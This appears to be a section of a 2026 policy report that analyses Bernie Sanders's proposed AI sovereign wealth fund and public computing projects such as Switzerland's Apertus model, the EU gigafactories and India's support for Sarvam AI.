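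Sanders's plan would not spend public money on these shares, but existing shareholders would lose half of what they own. Axios points out that they include pension funds and ordinary savers. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* puts the fund's value at $7 trillion, or about $20,500 per person. At that value, anyone with more than about $41,000 in AI shares would lose more than their part of the fund was worth, and everyone else, probably including most savers, would gain. The estimate assumes, however, that share prices would not fall because investors feared the new owner. Shareholders would probably also argue in court that the tax is really a seizure of property, for which the Constitution requires compensation.

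Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 per person a year. The bill does not guarantee anyone this amount, because Congress would decide how to divide what remained after the fund's running costs between direct payments and purposes such as health care, education and housing.

| | OpenAI's offer, as reported | Sanders's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Stake in each company | 5 percent, as a gift | 50 percent, as a tax |
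| Companies | OpenAI and other leading developers | All with more than $200 million a year from AI |
| Votes and board seats | None reported | Votes on all voting shares, and as many seats as these allow |
| Value of the fund | $42.6 billion from OpenAI alone | $7 trillion |
| Yearly payout per person at 5 percent | About $6 | About $1,020 |

### Why half the votes is not control

In his essay, Sanders promised the government "equal representation" on each company's board. On a board of ten, the fund's five directors could block any proposal, such as a merger, a budget or a new chief executive, because a tied vote fails. But the other five could block the fund's proposals in the same way, so the fund alone could not order a new safety test or dismiss a chief executive who refused to run one.

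The effect of a tie also depends on which decisions need the board's approval. Five public directors can block a new model if the company's rules require the board to approve each release, but not if the chief executive can release models without asking. The bill does not list the decisions that a board must approve, and the public directors would need at least one other vote to change the company's rules. Sanders says the American people must be able to "slow it down", but his bill would give them that power only at companies where the board already decides on releases.

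The same deadlock can occur at a shareholders' meeting, since 50 percent is not a majority. But some shareholders in a listed company usually don't vote. If the holders of a fifth of the private shares did not vote, the fund would win by 50 votes to 40. In a typical American board election the candidates with the most votes win, so the fund could perhaps fill every seat. The bill requires the fund's managers to elect as many directors as their shares "entitle" them to, which could mean half the board or all of it. The public might therefore control a listed company such as Nvidia but face deadlock at a private one whose few large investors all vote.

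### Directors with a public duty

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund, vote its shares and choose its directors. These directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They could do so even against the financial interests of the company or its other shareholders. Nobody could sue them or challenge a board decision for advancing these goals.

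Unlike COMSAT's presidential directors, Sanders's directors would clearly have a duty that set them apart from the rest of the board. In Hart and colleagues' economic model, they could refuse a cost cut that harmed outsiders without fearing a lawsuit from investors who wanted the savings.

The American Action Forum, a free-market research organisation headed by Douglas Holtz-Eakin, objects to this immunity because it removes a normal protection for shareholders. It also expects other directors to change their positions for fear of government retaliation. Shareholders could presumably still sue a director who took a bribe. A bigger problem is that the bill's five goals are broad and unranked, so a director could defend keeping an outdated data centre open as good for workers, or closing it as good for the environment.

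Publicity could make up for some of this lost accountability, but the bill contains a drafting mistake. It requires a yearly report on what each *commissioner* on a company board has done, but another clause bars commissioners from company boards, so the report would cover nobody if the bill is read literally. Congress could easily correct this. Recruiting the experts the directors need to judge an AI model would be harder, because the bill limits the commission's staff to government salaries, far below what AI developers pay.

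### A fund that gains from growth

In the *Schneier on Security* essay *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders agree with Bernie Sanders that the most urgent danger from AI is the concentration of wealth and power among a few company owners. They reject his proposed fund because it would tie the public's income to the companies' growth. If Nvidia rose from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, they argue, the fund's stake would double in value too, and its managers would support chip sales as eagerly as any private investor.

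The bill's figures indicate how strong this incentive could be. If a safety rule delayed new models and cut the value of AI companies by 10 percent, the fund would lose $700 billion, and its yearly payout would fall by $35 billion, or about $100 per person. Because the bill averages the fund's value over a single year, people would soon notice the smaller payments, but not an accident that the rule had prevented.

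Sanders's bill partly addresses this problem by directing the commission to keep companies solvent rather than earn the highest return. But members of Congress, who regulate the industry, would also care about the payments, because they would face voters who depend on its share prices. The bill forbids using the fund's money to rescue a failing AI company, but Congress could use other money and would have a new reason to do so.

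The payouts create another conflict because shares do not produce cash until the company pays a dividend or the owner sells. Axios reports that the bill prohibits sales and does not explain where the 5 percent would come from, but the bill's text says only that payouts may not *require* a sale. Without sales, the companies would have to pay $700 billion a year in dividends to give the fund its $350 billion, because private shareholders would receive the other half. The public directors would then have a reason to press for dividends, even if that left less money for new data centres and safety research.

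The Norwegian and Alaskan funds that Sanders cites as models avoid much of this trouble. Oil and gas revenue paid for both, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI* (2026). Norway's fund invests abroad, so it does not own the companies that Norwegian regulators supervise. Politics still affects both funds. Reason reports that Alaska's government takes money from its fund for the budget and that Norwegians argue over which companies are ethical enough to own. Alaska's payment to residents fell from $3,284 per person in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025, according to Sanders's own bill.

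Schneier and his co-author would share the wealth through taxes, for example on data centres' energy use, and use publicly run AI models to put pressure on private companies. But revenue from an energy tax also grows with the industry. They blame Norway's weak climate action on its fund's shares in oil companies, without giving figures. Much of Norway's oil income comes from taxes and from direct state holdings at home, so their example suggests that a tax can also make a government dependent on an industry. The dependence would probably be weaker than with shares, because revenue from a tax on this year's energy use does not fall when investors become more pessimistic about the next decade.

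### Who could dismiss the commissioners

The commission would have seven members with five-year terms, no more than four of them from the same party. The President would nominate four from lists written by the Senate majority leader and three from lists written by the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them. Sanders's office describes the lists as bipartisan, but both leaders normally belong to their chamber's largest party, and the bill requires them to consult a senior member of the other party for only five of the seats.

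The bill lets the President dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The law on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection rules, contained the same words. On 29 June 2026, eleven days after Sanders introduced his bill, the Supreme Court held that the FTC provision was unconstitutional. The Court ruled six to three and overruled a 1935 precedent that had allowed such limits, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains.

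The ruling covers more than the FTC. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, Congress may no longer shield the members of any multi-member agency that exercises executive power from dismissal by the president. Sanders's commission would belong to the Treasury, manage federal property and carry out a federal law, so a court would probably apply the ruling to it. Its defenders could argue that voting shares is more like running a pension fund than enforcing a law. They could also cite the Federal Reserve, since the law firm Paul, Weiss observes that the Court preserved its independence. But the National Constitution Center describes the Federal Reserve decision as narrow. The Court found that President Trump had not let the official he dismissed argue her case, and that finding would do little to help a new agency without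 the central bank's history.

If the protection against removal failed but the rest of the law remained in force, the President could dismiss any commissioner who voted against his wishes. He would still have to choose replacements from the same lists, but he could leave seats empty, and the bill sets no minimum number of commissioners for a vote. Two remaining commissioners loyal to him might then control half the votes in every large AI company. At Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, one presidential appointee already chairs both boards.

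Chief Justice John Roberts sees the President's power to remove officials as a form of democratic control. In his opinion, quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*, officials who use the President's power must answer to him so that he can answer to the people. This argument has some force for an ordinary agency, but it is less reassuring for a fund with influence over systems that millions of people use to find political information, because a President who misused that influence could make it harder for voters to hold him to account.

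### One owner in every boardroom

The American Action Forum also warns that a shareholder with a stake in every AI company could weaken competition between them. Suppose a price cut would raise one developer's profit by $100 million and reduce a rival's by $150 million. The developer's private owners would want the cut. A fund that owned half of both companies would gain $50 million and lose $75 million, so it would prefer to keep prices unchanged.

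The Forum overstates its case when it calls common ownership generally illegal. The law it cites, section 8 of the Clayton Act, bars a person from serving as a director of two competing companies. Investment funds routinely own shares in several competitors. The commission could send different people to each board, though they would all pursue the same goals for the same employer.

Common ownership might also make AI safer. If one developer could earn $100 million by releasing a model before testing was finished, again at a cost of $150 million to a rival, the fund would prefer the developer to wait. An owner of both companies has no reason to care which wins a race. This fits the research that linked state holdings across an industry to better environmental performance, although it could not prove that ownership was the cause.

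Sanders's bill may rule out this benefit. It forbids the commission from using its votes in competing companies in any way that "has the effect of coordinating" their competitive conduct. Votes that made both OpenAI and Anthropic test their models for three months would arguably coordinate the two companies' release dates. The Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the clause, because the directors at each company would have identical goals. Strict enforcement would stop the fund from slowing a race, but without it customers could face higher prices. Congress could avoid this choice by requiring every developer to test for three months.

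### A fund without votes

Kalash proposes instead that the government give up control of the companies. A separate public fund would hold small stakes in AI developers, and no ministry that regulates the companies or buys from them could manage it. The fund would have few or no votes, and would either take no board seats or fill them with independent people who have a narrow financial task. The companies would still face competition law, liability for harm and open bidding for government contracts, and the government would not promise to rescue them.

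Most of the problems with the commission would matter less under this plan. A President who dismissed the fund's managers would gain few shareholder votes, if any, and the fund could not easily stop companies from competing. But the government would still receive more money when AI companies grew. Separating the fund from the regulator does not help much when the same Congress spends the fund's income and writes the regulator's rules. Kalash recognises that a state that owns shares in a company may become less willing to investigate it. His legal safeguards would help, though later politicians could weaken them.

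He would also ask for benefits other than money in return for public support, such as cheap computing time for universities and startups, or safety documents held by a third party in case a developer fails. A government could require these by contract without owning any shares.

Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that critics of the government's recent deals overlook their "civic dividends". People who own part of an industry might take more interest in how it behaves. But the payments could equally make them more protective of its profits, and a fund without voting rights would give them no way to act on what they learned.

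### What the government can do without shares

In June 2026 the government showed that it could restrain AI developers without owning them. Anthropic disabled access to its most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, to comply with an export control directive. Avcioglu reports that the government let Anthropic restore access at the end of the month, after the company took steps to address officials' safety concerns. According to Artvoice, the government also held up the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The directive to Anthropic went further than five public directors on a tied board could, since they cannot withdraw a model already on sale.

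Officials also have informal influence, which they used at Nvidia even though the government owned no shares in it. On 17 November the company's board said it did not intend to bring back Jensen Huang, the chief executive who had resigned amid a security scandal. The board reversed this decision within a week, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed directors to reinstate him (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

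Ownership would therefore add less to the state's power to block companies' actions than Sanders suggests. It would give the state a claim on profits, which no directive does. A director could also learn of a risky plan early and question decisions that are hard to cover with a rule. But a law could provide some of these advantages by giving inspectors access to developers' records and staff.

An export control directive shares a weakness with Sanders's fund, because the President's officials decide when to use it. They could use it to restrict a dangerous model, or to punish a company whose executives had criticised the President. A law that set the tests a model must pass and let companies appeal to a court would limit this discretion more than shares or directives do.

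### After the November elections

In June, Roll Call (2026) judged the Sanders bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats have since won both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but the bill's prospects have not improved much. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists one sponsor and no action since the Senate referred the bill to its Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. The bill will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. A new version would normally need 60 votes in the Senate and President Trump's signature. Trump has called government stakes in AI companies "a beautiful thing" but has never backed taking half of each company.

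Democrats also disagree about whether the government should own stakes in companies at all. Jennifer Granholm, energy secretary under President Biden, said the government might take "a little bit of an ownership slice" for reasons of security or competitiveness (Harder 2026, *Democrats debate taking a page from Trump's economic playbook*). Senator Chris Van Hollen is open to federal stakes but worries about how little the Trump administration discloses. Representative Sean Casten calls buying stakes in public companies "so, so, so dangerous".

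The party's immediate plans concern investigations and regulation. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting a frontier AI bill to require audits of AI systems that help build their successors and more reporting of safety incidents. A group of business leaders wants the government to have legal authority to halt the deployment of models that could cause a catastrophe, and neither plan requires the government to own shares.

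Trump may expand the government's holdings without Congress. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* cites a report that he was considering a government stake in Nvidia. He told an interviewer in November that he would have "loved" one but worried about legal problems such as insider trading. He personally owns tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares, which the White House says outside institutions manage independently.

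Casten worries most about how the government would exit its investments. Harder quotes him as saying he has no idea how a future president could sell the Intel stake without making the share price collapse. Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations suggests appointing a federal chief investment officer to plan such sales. The Intel stake was worth about $25 billion in late November, and Sanders's fund would hold 280 times as much.

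## Public computing power in Switzerland, the European Union and India

A government can gain influence over AI by supplying the costly computing power needed to train large models, rather than by taking shares in leading AI companies. It can use this computing power to build public models or provide it in exchange for something else. Switzerland gave researchers time on its national supercomputer, and they built an open language model called Apertus without a company. The European Union is raising money for AI gigafactories, very large computing centres that public and private partners are to own jointly. India subsidises computing power for private developers such as Sarvam AI, and reports have suggested that the government might take a small stake in that company.

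### The argument for public AI

*An Alternative to Regulation* (Vincent, Bau and colleagues, 2023) uses the term public AI for models that anyone can use and that accountable public bodies fund, provide and govern. Such a body could be a national agency, like a health service, or something closer to a library. State ownership alone does not meet this definition, because a state-owned company may not be accountable to the public. Saudi citizens, for example, cannot vote out the people who run HUMAIN, which the Saudi state controls.

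The case for public AI starts from the limits of regulation. The Public AI Network (2024), a group that promotes public AI projects, argues that rules let a society slow AI development but not direct it, and that companies often withdraw from a regulated market rather than change their plans. On this view, a cheap, good public service would give customers an alternative and so put pressure on private companies. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders had this pressure in mind when they preferred public models to Bernie Sanders's fund.

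Vincent and colleagues add that officials who build a model learn things they cannot learn by regulating one. The British officials who oversaw the Post Office might have asked better questions about Horizon if some of them had run a large computer system themselves. Researchers could also study the inner workings of a public model, whereas private companies often keep those of their own models secret.

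A government that gives its model away also avoids the conflict of interest that comes with owning shares, because it has no profits to protect. It may still want to protect the project's reputation, as the Post Office did with its brand.

Public AI does not stop a private company from releasing a dangerous model. It can replace a private service for the people who choose it, but everyone else still needs rules. Vincent and colleagues present public AI as a complement to regulation as well as an alternative.

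### Who runs Apertus and who pays for it

ETH Zurich and EPFL, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, lead the Swiss AI Initiative, which started in December 2023. According to EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative*, it began with more than 10 million GPU hours. A GPU hour is one hour's use of one of the chips that train AI models. The chips are in Alps, a supercomputer run by the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, in Lugano.

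In the first phase, until September 2024, a scientific steering committee appointed the project leaders, allocated resources and set the direction. The two universities had equal votes and CSCS sent an observer, according to the Swiss AI Initiative. Three of the four listed committee members also led projects that depended on the committee's decisions. Two of them, Martin Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut, lead Apertus with Imanol Schlag. Scientists often distribute research money this way because few other people can judge the proposals, but it is still a conflict of interest. All four members were from the two universities, so the committee had no outsider to question how much computing power a colleague's project received.

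The universities have since put the initiative under a new Swiss National AI Institute, whose supervisory and management bodies they staff equally. The ETH Board, which supervises both universities, granted the initiative CHF 20 million for 2025 to 2028, according to the board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*. The universities add their own money, and EPFL also mentions industry partnerships and donations. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* names one strategic partner, the mostly state-owned telephone company Swisscom.

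The grant understates the cost because it leaves out the computing time. If a GPU hour were worth CHF 2, the first 10 million hours would have been worth as much as the whole four-year grant.

Swiss citizens control Apertus only through a long chain of institutions, much as they would control a state-owned company. But this chain includes no private shareholders, and professors have less reason than executives to put revenue first.

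### What the universities released

The first Apertus models came out in September 2025, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that training the larger one took about 6 million GPU hours on up to 4,096 GPUs, not counting failures and other overheads. The training used 6.74 × 10²⁴ calculations, about two-thirds of the threshold for a large model in Sanders's bill.

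Many developers publish a model's parameters but keep the training data and most of the code private. The Apertus team also published its code, its scripts for preparing the data and intermediate versions of the model, under a licence that allows commercial use. Other researchers can therefore check how the team built the model, or repeat the work if they have a supercomputer.

The team used only openly available data and excluded websites that had opted out of AI crawling. It also applied the opt-outs in force in January 2025 to pages collected in earlier years. Respecting these opt-outs removed 8 percent of the English data and 4 percent of the non-English data (Lavrovsky, 2026, *Unlocking new insights in Digital Heritage*). The team also changed the training method to keep the model from reciting its sources. In tests, the model did not reproduce passages word for word even when they had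 appeared 128 times in training.

These choices are a different way to address Furendal's complaint that AI companies fence off a commons. The people whose writing was used to train Apertus receive no dividend, but they could refuse to take part and can use the model for free.

AIAL, a research group that assesses developers' public summaries of their training data, gave the first version of Apertus 92.9 percent for transparency. In *Apertus v1.5*, it gave the 2026 version 54.2 percent and criticized the summary for mentioning crawlers without explaining how the team used them. AIAL also wrote that the new summary largely meets the same standards as the first, which makes the size of the drop hard to interpret.

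Releasing Apertus openly also means giving up control over how people use it. Anyone who has downloaded the model can keep a copy, so nobody can recall it, whereas Anthropic could disable access to its models when the American government demanded it. The team plans to release new versions at least twice a year to take account of requests to delete personal data, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus-v1.5-8B*, but it can only advise users to install them.

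Before the first release of Apertus, Hernández-Cano and colleagues checked by hand whether it would help with weapons and other dangerous tasks, and found no reason to delay the release. They also tested it with prompts people wrote to get around a model's safeguards. The larger Apertus model scored 36.2, where lower is safer. Two models of similar size, Meta's Llama 3.3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, scored 41.6 and 10.1 respectively. Weak safeguards do limited damage while Apertus is far behind the best models, but they would matter more if it caught up.

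### How Apertus compares with current models

Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss AI company that works with Apertus, estimates that the first version of Apertus was about two years behind the best American models when it came out (Ibrahim 2026, *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*). Ibrahim also reports that the original 70-billion-parameter model is well behind open models of its size in programming, mathematics and reasoning.

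The Zurich digital agency Liip runs a chatbot that answers questions about the city. Liip's *Apertus 1.5* compares the July 2026 version with GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family.

| Measure | Apertus 1.0 | Apertus 1.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers to real users | 40% | 59% | 87% |
| Good answers to the same 20 questions | 65% | 75% | 95% |
| How well answers to real users kept to the sources (maximum 1) | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.84 |

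The comparison is small and not quite fair to Apertus. Luna received up to twice as much source material with each question, and the two systems used different search software. For a question about the population of Zurich, for example, the search software for Apertus ranked old statistics above current ones. Some of the gap therefore comes from the software around the model.

Liip gave Apertus less material to save money, because each unit of text cost about four times as much as with Luna. Apertus is free, but the machines that run it are not. Liip would like a version with between 8 and 70 billion parameters to reduce this cost.

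Apertus does better where privacy and languages matter more than general ability. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive government documents without sending them to a commercial provider, according to CSCS (2026). People had downloaded Apertus more than four million times by September 2026, but a download does not show that anyone uses it. The number of known deployments is a better measure, and it is modest for a national project. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the project's user community, told Ibrahim that he knew of at least 70 outside the project.

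Apertus 1.5 can also handle images and audio, and it can reason through a problem before answering. Its technical report, *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), came out in October. The researchers will receive voluntary feedback from users of the Swiss company Proton's AI assistant, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026). This should reduce their disadvantage against private developers, who improve their models with feedback from millions of customers. Version 2.0 is due in early 2027.

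### Cost, speed and budgets

The grant for Apertus averages CHF 5 million a year, while Belfield expected an allied project at the frontier to cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The Swiss can spend so little because Apertus, in Schlag's words, "is not about competing with frontier models".

*Public AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, defends this choice, arguing that public projects should reduce dependence on a few companies instead of trying to match their spending. But it also calls for public models "as close as possible to the frontier", which would be expensive for any government.

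Vincent and colleagues warn that a public model may become irrelevant if it is not competitive, though building one can still give a government expertise and help science. Work on Apertus has trained researchers, and the model has found some public uses, but Liip's results suggest that it is neither good enough nor cheap enough to make OpenAI change its behaviour. So there is still no evidence from Switzerland that competition from public models will discipline private companies.

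Faster progress would need more computing power, but other scientists want to use Alps too. The 4,096 GPUs that trained the larger Apertus are 38 percent of the machine, and the team estimates that a full training run would occupy them for about 90 days. Lavrovsky admits that people disagree about how much of the public computing power Apertus should get. In August 2026 the Swiss AI Initiative's *4th Large Project Call* invited other large projects to apply for time on Alps. A university that needs more chips has to persuade its funders to pay for them, since it can't sell shares or borrow money as a company can.

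The Swiss grant is safer than a yearly budget, which a legislature could cut halfway through a project. But it ends in 2028, and Apertus earns no revenue to replace it. If the funding stopped, people could keep using the models already released. This provides some of the permanence that the Public AI Network wants from public goods, but old models soon lose their value, and nobody would be paid to handle new deletion requests.

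Private companies also benefit from the public's spending. Nvidia makes the chips in Alps, and Amazon and Microsoft offer Apertus through their cloud services without having to pay the universities. *Public AI* recommends that anyone who benefits from public AI resources follow the same public-interest principles. Such conditions would stop companies from taking the model without contributing anything in return, but they would also make Apertus less open. The present licence at least offers everyone the same terms, from Microsoft to a small Swiss competitor.

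### Sharing the European gigafactories

Companies would own part of the machines at the gigafactories as well as use them. Kalash sees the European Union's fundraising for these centres as part of a wider attempt by governments to avoid depending on private or foreign infrastructure. Joint ownership helps governments build more than they could afford alone. How much control it gives the public depends on who votes, who gets the computing time and what happens when the partners' interests conflict.

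If governments paid a third of the cost of a centre, companies paid the rest, and votes were proportional to funding, the companies could win every decision that needed a simple majority. The governments would need a list of decisions that required their consent, as America's allies had at Intelsat.

A third of the computing time might also be less useful than it sounds. The Apertus team had thousands of GPUs for months, with spare machines in case some failed. Researchers could not train a model of that size if they got only a few hundred GPUs at a time, or could use them only at night. A useful access agreement would have to guarantee large, continuous blocks of computing time.

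A part-owner that was also a large customer could gain from cheap computing time at the other owners' expense, as Aramco could at HUMAIN. The directors representing it could abstain from decisions about its contracts, as the telephone carriers' directors sometimes did at COMSAT, and an outside auditor could check the prices.

*Public AI* also recommends attaching public-interest conditions to computing time. A government that writes these conditions into the contract before it pays does not need to win a board vote later. Joint ownership can give the public control, a financial return, both or neither, depending on what the partners agree.

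### Computing power in exchange for shares in India

The IndiaAI Mission, the Indian government's domestic AI programme, supports companies with public money and access to computing power. In July 2026 Kalash mentioned reports that the government could take a small stake in Sarvam AI, a leading Indian AI company, as a result of this support. He gave no percentage or terms. He considered the principle more important than the stake's size, because a state that helps create a valuable company with public computing power may ask for part of the value.

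The public's return on such a deal depends on the price the state pays for its shares. Suppose a state gives ₹1 billion of computing power to a company worth ₹9 billion. An investor who put in the same amount in cash would expect 10 percent of the shares. If the state accepted 2 percent, it would receive shares worth ₹200 million and give away the other ₹800 million. That might be a reasonable subsidy for a company the country needs, but it would be a poor investment. Later share issues would shrink the 2 percent unless the agreement gave the state extra shares each time, as Sanders's bill would.

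A stake this small would not give the government control unless it came with special rights, but it could still tempt the officials who distribute subsidised computing power to favour Sarvam over its competitors. Holding the shares in the separate fund that Kalash proposes would reduce this temptation.

Kalash also suggests terms that could be worth more to the public than a few shares. The state could ask for a percentage of revenue, or a guarantee that the company will keep running any systems that public services depend on. The guarantee would give the government some control over what matters most to it without a board seat.

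If a government subsidises a company's computing power without asking for shares or setting conditions, the public gets no control and no financial return, and can only hope that the company will be useful. A small stake in Sarvam would give the Indian public a financial return if the company succeeded, but its managers would still make the decisions. In Switzerland, public institutions decide how to build Apertus, but the treasury earns nothing from it, and the researchers will need new funding when their grant runs out in 2028.
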